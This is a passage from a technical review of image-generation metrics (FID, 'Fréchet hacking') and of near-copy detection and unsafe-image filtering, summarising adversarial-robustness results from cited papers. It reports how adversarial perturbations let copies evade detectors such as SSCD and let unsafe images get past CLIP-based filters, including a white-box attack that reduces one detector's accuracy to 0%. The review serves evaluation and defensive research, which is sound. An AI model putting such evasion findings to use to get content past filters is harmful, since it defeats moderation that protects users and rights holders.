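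In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this behavior Fréchet hacking. They froze the same small generator and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The noise was plainly visible, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They also followed another generator as it trained on FID. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. The training score did not show that stopping earlier would have given a better generator by CLIP's measure.

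Their remedy adds an encoder that keeps learning during training. It learns features that separate real from generated images, and the generator then learns to remove the difference. The table compares this with two other additions to FD-loss, one that evaluates small patches of the image and one based on distillation. The last column averages the ratios for three encoders that no version used in its fixed training loss.

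| Training method | FID | Average ratio, three other encoders |
|---|---|---|
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 8.45 |
| FD-loss and patch critic | 0.90 | 8.90 |
| FD-loss and distillation | 1.77 | 6.75 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 6.03 |

*Figures from Gao and colleagues, for the generator JiT-B.*

AdvFD gives the best result on both FID and the other encoders. If it were not an option, someone choosing by FID would add the patch critic, which gives the worst result on the other encoders, and reject distillation, which does better on them. Even AdvFD's generator is about six times as far from the training images as real photographs are.

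Neither study tried an adversarially trained encoder like the one in R-FID. With such an encoder, a faint noise pattern should improve the score less, but a generator that trains on it for thousands of steps might learn to exploit other weaknesses.

Training on FID can be legitimate if other evidence confirms the result. *Joint Training of Image Generator and Detector for Road Defect Detection* (2025) added an FID loss to a generator of damaged road surfaces and reported that FID improved from 37.04 to 32.68. That improvement alone is weak evidence, because the generator was trained to lower FID. But the defects also had fewer artifacts around their edges, and the generated images improved the detector they were meant to help train.

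### Choosing settings by FID

Choosing among finished versions is a milder form of optimization. *TraceSampler* (2026), a method for generating images in fewer steps, chose its settings "primarily by FID," with two other measures as checks. Picking from a few settings is much less likely to exploit a blind spot than taking thousands of gradient steps, but it favors versions that scored well by chance. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that retraining the same generator from a different random start changes FID by about 1.3%. If ten equally good training runs vary by that much, the lowest FID will be about 2% below the average by chance. The paper advises treating gaps smaller than about 2% as inconclusive and notes that generating more images from the same trained network doesn't remove this variation.

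FID can also move in the wrong direction when a generator's settings change. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, which turns noise into a picture over a series of steps. More steps raise its ImageReward, a learned estimate of how much people will like an image, but worsen its FID against COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. Raising the guidance scale, which makes images follow the prompt more closely, has the same effect.

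To find the cause, Lee and Kim split FID into a sum of contributions from separate directions in feature space. When the number of steps rises from 15 to 50, two thirds of the increase in FID comes from one direction, which they associate with simple composition. With more steps, the pictures drift towards a single clean subject, while COCO's photographs are often cluttered.

FID measured a real difference here, but not a loss of quality. Researchers often accept a method for speeding up generation if it doesn't raise FID, so on COCO they could accept one that makes each picture worse. ImageReward is also a learned score, so it can't prove that the pictures improved, but its disagreement with FID is a good reason to look at them.

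### The case for ordinary metrics

Adversarial images are rare by construction, and nothing pushes a generator to produce them if it has never trained on the metric. Despite their results, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID highly dependable for following a training run and spotting failures. Based on conversations with people who have trained more than 10,000 generators, they also say that when tuning a generator's settings improves FID, the images generally look better too. They expect problems mainly in comparisons between generators with very different designs or training methods.

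Optimizing FID directly can still improve a generator's images. In Yang and colleagues' test, the generator trained on Inception looked better than the original, and its six-encoder average improved too. The divergence came later in training, with a higher learning rate, or in other generators. A metric that misses some flaws can still be useful while the images have many flaws that it does detect.

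Robust metrics also have drawbacks. The robust CLIP encoders of Croce and colleagues did poorly on BAPPS triplets with nearly identical candidates, and competing generators or restoration programs often produce images that are just as similar. R-FID with κ = 128 gives almost the same score to StyleGAN2 faces with α = 0.9 and α = 1.0 (113.7 and 113.8), although the second set is more varied and has more artifacts. The added variety and artifacts may cancel out in the score, or the encoder may miss both. A robust metric should therefore be used alongside the usual one, not in place of it.

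### A sound comparison

The most useful precaution is to score generators with an encoder that played no part in making them. This excludes any encoder used in the training loss, to filter the training images, to guide sampling or to help choose the final version. An encoder similar to one of these provides only a partial check. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected images to match Inception's most likely classes, the distance computed with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, fell almost as much as FID on some datasets. The distance hardly changed when computed with CLIP or with SwAV, which learned without class labels.

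*Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (2023) is an early example of this check in image compression. It reported a better FID than an earlier neural codec, and the advantage remained when it recomputed the results with SwAV features to test whether its codec had merely learned to match ImageNet classes.

The same rule applies to restoration, where each output is compared with an original, usually by LPIPS or a similar distance. A network trained on LPIPS with VGG will probably also score better than it should under LPIPS with AlexNet, because attacks transfer between the two. DreamSim or a robust CLIP distance would be more independent, provided that neither was used in training.

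Some differences in score come from the measurement, so every generator needs to be scored under the same conditions. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) found that using 25,000 images instead of 50,000 raised FID by 0.66 on average. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but adding 0.66 would nearly double the best FID scores of 2026.

FID also depends on the reference images. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) compared six datasets and found that FID follows image quality more closely when the reference images are much alike, as in FFHQ, and variety more closely when they are diverse. It suggests evaluating generators with reference sets of similar images. General text-to-image systems can't be evaluated this way, so for them the paper recommends reporting how spread out the reference set is.

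A robust score such as R-FID is most informative when reported with a few reference values. Scores for a second set of real photographs, and for real photographs with slight blur or noise, help readers judge how large a given difference is on that encoder's scale. If a generator does well on FID and on an independent encoder but badly on the robust one, its images may contain faint patterns that improve its scores on ordinary networks. The robust encoder might also be penalizing the images too heavily, as it perhaps does with StyleGAN2's.

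People have to settle such disagreements. Yang and colleagues showed voters two grids of nine images from the same class, in random order and without the generators' names, and asked which looked more realistic. Voters could also choose a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side. Seventeen people cast 2,929 votes across six comparisons. If the votes were spread evenly, each comparison had about 490, which gives a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because votes from the same person are not independent.

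Such a study is cheap enough to run on the few pairs of generators about which the metrics disagree. But nine images reveal little about variety and can't show whether a generator has memorized its training images. A generator that produced the same few excellent pictures of each class could win every vote, so a comparison still needs a measure of variety, such as recall, which estimates how much of the range of real images a generator covers. In the published comparisons, recall is usually computed from ImageNet features too, so it also needs an independent encoder.

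## Finding near-copies and filtering images

A near-copy is an image that reproduces another with only small changes. Websites search for near-copies of banned or copyrighted pictures, and researchers search for training images that a generator has reproduced. In both cases, an encoder computes an embedding for every picture in a collection. The system then embeds each new picture (the query), finds its nearest neighbors in the collection, and reports a match if their similarity to the query is above a threshold. A content filter can run the same search without a threshold and give the query the label of its nearest neighbor.

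### Missed copies and false matches

Suppose a system reports a match when the cosine similarity is at least 0.5. An uploaded photograph has a similarity of 0.80 to its original and 0.30 to the closest unrelated picture, so the system matches it correctly. If cropping lowers the 0.80 to 0.62, the system still finds the copy, but it misses the copy if an adversarial perturbation lowers the similarity to 0.45. A perturbation that raises the 0.30 to 0.55 causes a false match.

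Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch the perturbed copy but also match more unrelated pictures. The number of false matches grows with the size of the collection. If each comparison with an unrelated picture has probability *p* of being a false match, a query against *N* such pictures produces *Np* false matches on average. With *p* at one in ten million, a collection of 100,000 pictures gives an average of one false match per 100 queries, and a collection of ten million gives one per query.

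Robust accuracy on 2AFC triplets doesn't measure these errors directly, because it depends only on which of two distances is smaller. An attack that raised all of a query's distances by 0.35 would preserve every ranking but still hide the copy in this example.

### Checking generators with SSCD

*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSCD, an encoder built to find copies. It learns to give edited versions of the same photograph similar embeddings and different photographs dissimilar ones. An extra term in the training loss spreads the embeddings out. *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (2024) explains that an even spread keeps each image as far as possible from its closest neighbors, including pictures that merely look similar. This should help a single similarity threshold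 work across many kinds of picture.

To check whether a generator copies its training images, researchers compare its outputs with those images and often count an SSCD similarity above 0.5 as a copy. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) uses a cutoff of 0.7. In its tests, prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce training images gave outputs with an average similarity of 0.90 to those images. The average for other training prompts was 0.17, so either cutoff would separate the two groups.

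The choice of cutoff matters more for images in between. Kowalczuk and colleagues also optimized the generator's text input to imitate training images that the generator had not memorized. The resulting images had similar subjects but clearly differed from the originals, with an average similarity of 0.48. A cutoff of 0.7 counted almost none of them as copies, while a cutoff of 0.5 would presumably count many.

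A low similarity score also applies only to the images that someone has generated. One method of removing memorized pictures from the generator lowered the average similarity from 0.90 to 0.20, but Kowalczuk and colleagues raised it back to 0.76 with optimized text inputs. The pictures were still in the model, although the original prompts no longer retrieved them.

Summary scores can hide changes too. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) criticize the common practice of reporting the 95th percentile of SSCD similarities. Suppose 30 of 1,000 generated images are copies and a new training method cuts this to 10. The 95th percentile may not change, because it is roughly the 50th-highest similarity, which is below those of all the copies in both cases. Kriplani and colleagues recommend counting the images above each of several similarity thresholds and using SSCD only with collections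 that resemble its training data, such as ImageNet or the web images in LAION.

### Flips, blur and occlusion

*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026) edits one generated image in ten ways and compares each version with the same reference picture. The table shows the results for SSCD and for ADMCD, the paper's own detector, which combines three encoders.

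| Edit | SSCD similarity | ADMCD similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.680 | 0.974 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.594 | 0.923 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.443 | 0.940 |
| Poisson noise | 0.429 | 0.929 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.485 | 0.871 |
| Speckle noise | 0.407 | 0.894 |
| 20% crop | 0.577 | 0.970 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.404 | 0.886 |
| Vertical flip | 0.464 | 0.857 |
| 10% occlusion | 0.391 | 0.748 |
| 30° rotation | 0.489 | 0.939 |

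*Figures from Chen and colleagues.*

With a cutoff of 0.5, SSCD matches the unedited image but only two of the ten edited versions. With a cutoff of 0.7, it misses even the unedited image. ADMCD misses seven of the ten edited versions because their scores fall below its cutoff of 0.938, although Chen and colleagues describe it as stable because its scores stay high.

These figures call for some caution because they come from a single pair of images and the paper's reference list gives the wrong source for SSCD. They also make SSCD look much worse than larger tests do, probably because the generated image was an imperfect copy to begin with. It started at 0.68 and lost 0.28 when flipped, which took it below 0.5. An exact copy starts near 1.0 and would still be well above 0.5 after the same loss. Ordinary edits are therefore a bigger problem when the generator has reproduced a picture only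 approximately.

### Partial copies and shared templates

A generator may copy only a background or a single object. One embedding for the whole image mixes the copied part with everything else, and Kowalczuk and colleagues found that SSCD scores failed to measure partial copying correctly.

*The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) tested partial copying with images in which a known share of the patches had been replaced with patches from another image. The paper's own score divides each image into 16 patches and counts how many closely match some patch of the reference. It averaged 0.97 for complete copies, 0.51 for 50% overlap, 0.27 for 25% overlap and 0.02 for unrelated pairs. SSCD's scores were more scattered at 25% and 50% overlap. The test suits the patch score because the copied material consisted of whole patches, but it shows that an intermediate SSCD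 score is a poor guide to how much of an image has been reused.

Shared material can also cause the opposite error, a false match. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large training dataset, used SSCD to remove duplicates and found that it matched two quotation images with the same portrait but different text, at a similarity of 0.91. The match was false for this dataset because a generator can learn to render text from such pairs, though it might be correct for the photographer who took the portrait.

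### A large test with ordinary edits

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested copy detection on a collection of 98,985 images, mostly from a product catalog. They set each method's threshold so that about one in ten million comparisons with an unrelated picture would give a false match, then searched for edited versions of 2,000 pictures in the collection.

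The test includes perceptual hashes, which are short codes computed from images. They take little storage, and a system can compare two of them quickly by counting the bits that differ. PDQ, a hash from Meta, computes 256 bits from an image's coarse pattern of light and dark. DINOHash, from *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025), reduces a DINOv2 embedding to 96 bits and uses adversarial training to keep those bits stable under small perturbations.

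| Method | Original ranked first, % | Detected at the strict threshold, % |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 92.9 | 71.2 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B) | 87.2 | 65.0 |
| OpenCLIP (ViT-B/32) | 86.4 | 35.6 |
| PDQ | 57.9 | 49.5 |
| DINOHash | 76.9 | 23.7 |

*Figures from Kazempourradi and colleagues.*

OpenCLIP ranks the original first nearly as often as DINOv2 does, but it detects far fewer copies. Many unrelated pictures also score highly with CLIP, so the threshold has to be high, and many real copies fall below it. DINOHash does worst at the strict threshold. Its adversarial training and its short code may each be partly responsible, but the test doesn't separate their effects.

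PDQ handles compression, resizing and color changes almost perfectly but fails on geometric changes. When a crop kept 70% of each side, PDQ never ranked the original first, while SSCD did so 98% of the time. PDQ's detection rate rose to 54.6% when the search also used flipped and quarter-turned versions of the query. Partial copies were hard for every method. The best method ranked the original first 58% of the time when it was pasted at half size onto another photograph, and 18% of the time when it appeared inside a screenshot.

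Detection depends as much on the collection as on the encoder. Catalogs often reuse a design, such as the same artwork on several phone cases. Kazempourradi and colleagues normally treated such variants as one item. When they counted the variants as different items, the threshold had to exclude them, and SSCD's detection rate fell from 72.5% to 23.6% at a threshold that allowed false matches for 1% of queries. Checking whether local details of the two pictures lined up didn't solve this, because the variants share those details.

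An invisible change can stop a hash from matching a copy to its original, even when the change isn't meant as an attack. In the same study, adding an invisible watermark moved the code of 62% of images past the match threshold for ISCC, an open standard for identifying media files.

### Deliberate attacks on retrieval and filtering

Chen and colleagues call their edits "attacks," but they did not search for the change that would most damage SSCD's performance. An adversarial perturbation targets a particular encoder, unlike a blur or a crop, which is the same for any encoder. Good results on ordinary edits are therefore weak evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks.

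Croce and colleagues tested deliberate attacks on two related tasks. One is to find other photographs of the same landmark among about 5,000 pictures of Oxford or 6,300 of Paris, with 70 queries for each city. Each query gets a score, and the mean of these scores is the mean average precision. A query's score is the average, over the correct pictures, of the share of results down to that picture that are correct. If the only two correct pictures come first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the query scores 0.75.

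The other task is to detect unsafe (sexually explicit) images. The system compares each query with 1,500 labeled pictures, split equally between safe, unsafe and borderline, and gives it the label of the most similar one. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 in the landmark test and 8/255 in the unsafe-image test.

| Metric | Unsafe images, no attack | Unsafe images, attacked | Oxford, no attack | Oxford, attacked | Paris, no attack | Paris, attacked |
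|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6 | 4.2 | 44.7 | 0.9 | 74.6 | 2.4 |
| DreamSim | 95.6 | 5.4 | 44.5 | 0.8 | 69.4 | 3.2 |
| R-LPIPS | 62.6 | 35.2 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 10.3 | 7.2 |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 65.8 | 26.2 | 13.9 | 7.7 | 21.2 | 15.6 |
| Robust DINO (FARE) | 84.4 | 67.1 | 33.0 | 30.6 | 57.5 | 54.0 |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 92.2 | 75.0 | 42.2 | 33.4 | 64.1 | 58.6 |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | 79.0 | 70.4 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 58.8 | 57.4 |

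*Correct detection of unsafe images and mean average precision for landmarks (the medium-difficulty sets), in %, from Croce and colleagues. All three CLIP versions use ConvNeXt.*

Without an attack, robust CLIP trained with FARE detects unsafe images about as well as ordinary CLIP, and it keeps 75.0% accuracy under attack. Its scores drop more on landmarks, especially in Paris, where its score without an attack is 10.5 points below ordinary CLIP's. R-LPIPS and LipSim do poorly on both tasks even with unaltered images. Under attack, R-LPIPS has 35.2% accuracy, about what guessing among three labels would give.

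FARE also beats TeCoA here without an attack, although TeCoA did better on NIGHTS. Croce and colleagues attribute FARE's advantage here to its training objective, which is to preserve the original embeddings.

Robust CLIP labeled 18.6% of attacked unsafe images "safe" and 6.4% "borderline," which together make up the remaining 25%. If people reviewed the borderline images, 18.6% would still get through, compared with 89.0% for ordinary CLIP. Tuning robust CLIP on NIGHTS reduces its share from 18.6% to 9.0%, but the tuned version labels only 78.4% of ordinary safe images correctly, down from 88.6%.

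Robust CLIP is weaker against attacks that make safe images look unsafe. These attacks cut its accuracy on safe images from 88.6% to 50.6%, though CLIP and DreamSim fell to 1% or less. An attacker trying to flood a filter with false alarms could therefore still succeed about half the time.

In a similar test of filtering unsafe images from ImageNet, with only two labels, accuracy on unsafe images fell from 98.0% to 92.4% for robust CLIP, from 99.1% to 9.9% for CLIP, and from 98.2% to 19.5% for DreamSim.

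### Adding a robust filter to an existing one

The LAION-5B team filtered its dataset of several billion captioned web images with a detector that runs a small classifier on CLIP embeddings. Croce and colleagues combined this detector with robust CLIP and rejected an image if either labeled it unsafe. This test has no borderline class, so the figures for robust CLIP are higher than those given earlier.

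| Filter | Safe images accepted, no attack | Unsafe images rejected, no attack | Unsafe images rejected, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 98.2 | 99.6 | 28.2 |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 92.2 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| Both combined | 89.6 | 99.8 | 91.0 |

*Figures in %, from Croce and colleagues.*

Under attack, the combined filter rejects 91.0% of unsafe images, more than three times as many as the LAION detector alone. It also wrongly rejects 10.4% of ordinary safe images, up from 1.8%. In a collection with a billion safe images, that increase would remove another 86 million. Croce and colleagues consider the loss acceptable for a training set, where harmful images matter more than missing ones. It would be harder to defend on a website, because the rejected pictures would belong to users.

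The 91.0% rate also depends on the attacker not knowing the LAION detector's final classifier. An attack with full access to the detector reduced its accuracy on unsafe images to 0%. Under such an attack, the combination would reject about 82.8%, the same as robust CLIP alone.

### How much carries over to near-copies

Neither of these tasks involves near-copies. In the landmark test, the right answer is a different photograph of the same building, which a copy detector should usually reject. Every query has correct answers in the collection, so the test doesn't measure how often a query without a match produces a false one.

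Robust CLIP would probably miss fewer copies under attack, because its embeddings move less. It is less clear whether this would hold at a strict threshold. Ordinary OpenCLIP detects only 35.6% of edited copies at such a threshold, and adversarial training might make slightly different pictures even harder to tell apart. DINOv2 looks like a better starting point, since it detected 65.0% in the same test. No one appears to have published a test of the robust CLIP or DINO encoders on near-copies at a fixed false-match rate.

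### Direct attacks on copy detectors

The most direct evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who attacked eight copy detectors in 2026, including SSCD and two certified CertPHash models. The table shows how often an altered copy escaped detection, with and without DualShield, their defense based on noisy comparisons and small changes to the published originals. The black-box attack uses only the scores the detector returns.

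| Detector | Defense | White-box attack | Black-box attack | Mild ordinary edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | None | 100.0 | 73.1 | 0.5 |
| | DualShield | 3.3 | 5.9 | 23.6 |
| NeuralHash | None | 100.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| | DualShield | 20.6 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| DINOHash | None | 100.0 | 15.6 | 0.5 |
| | DualShield | 14.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| CertPHash (C-PDNA) | None | 94.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| | DualShield | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

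*Missed copies in %, from Sun and colleagues. Attack figures are averages over three budgets.*

Sun and colleagues found that SSCD without a defense misses 0.5% of mildly edited copies and 100% of those altered by a white-box attack, so robustness to mild edits doesn't imply robustness to attacks. They compared binary codes and counted two images as a match if at most 20% of the bits differed, so these miss rates don't translate directly to a cosine cutoff of 0.5.

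The attacks were also strong enough to be visible. The smallest ℓ2 budget was 40, on images of 512×512 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 786,432 values, that budget changes each by 11.5 gray levels, and the largest budget, 180, by about 52. DINOHash's adversarial training gave no protection against the white-box attack at these sizes, but it may still help against the much smaller perturbations it was meant for. The result for CertPHash is consistent with its certificate, because the smallest attack budget is 135 times the average certified radius of C-PDNA, which is about 0.30.

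DualShield reduces the average success of white-box attacks across all eight detectors from 98.6% to 11.8%. It stops nearly all of them at the smallest budget, but 30.8% still succeed at the largest. These figures may be too favorable, because the paper's description of its attack settings doesn't include averaging gradients over the defense's random noise, the step that broke several earlier random defenses.

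Protecting SSCD with DualShield makes it worse at finding ordinary copies. It misses 23.6% of copies with even the mildest edits tested, mainly crops and rotations. Most people who repost a picture probably crop it rather than attack the detector, so a website could miss more copies than it did without DualShield. DINOHash and C-PDNA lose much less accuracy.

DualShield also has to alter each original before publication, so it can't fully protect pictures already online. The alterations are sometimes visible. For DINOHash, the average SSIM between the original and altered pictures was 0.70, where 1 means identical. A certified decision takes 5,100 noisy comparisons, which is practical for a few candidates but not for every picture in a large collection. A faster search would have to choose the candidates first, and an attack that defeated it would keep the copy from reaching the protected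 comparison.
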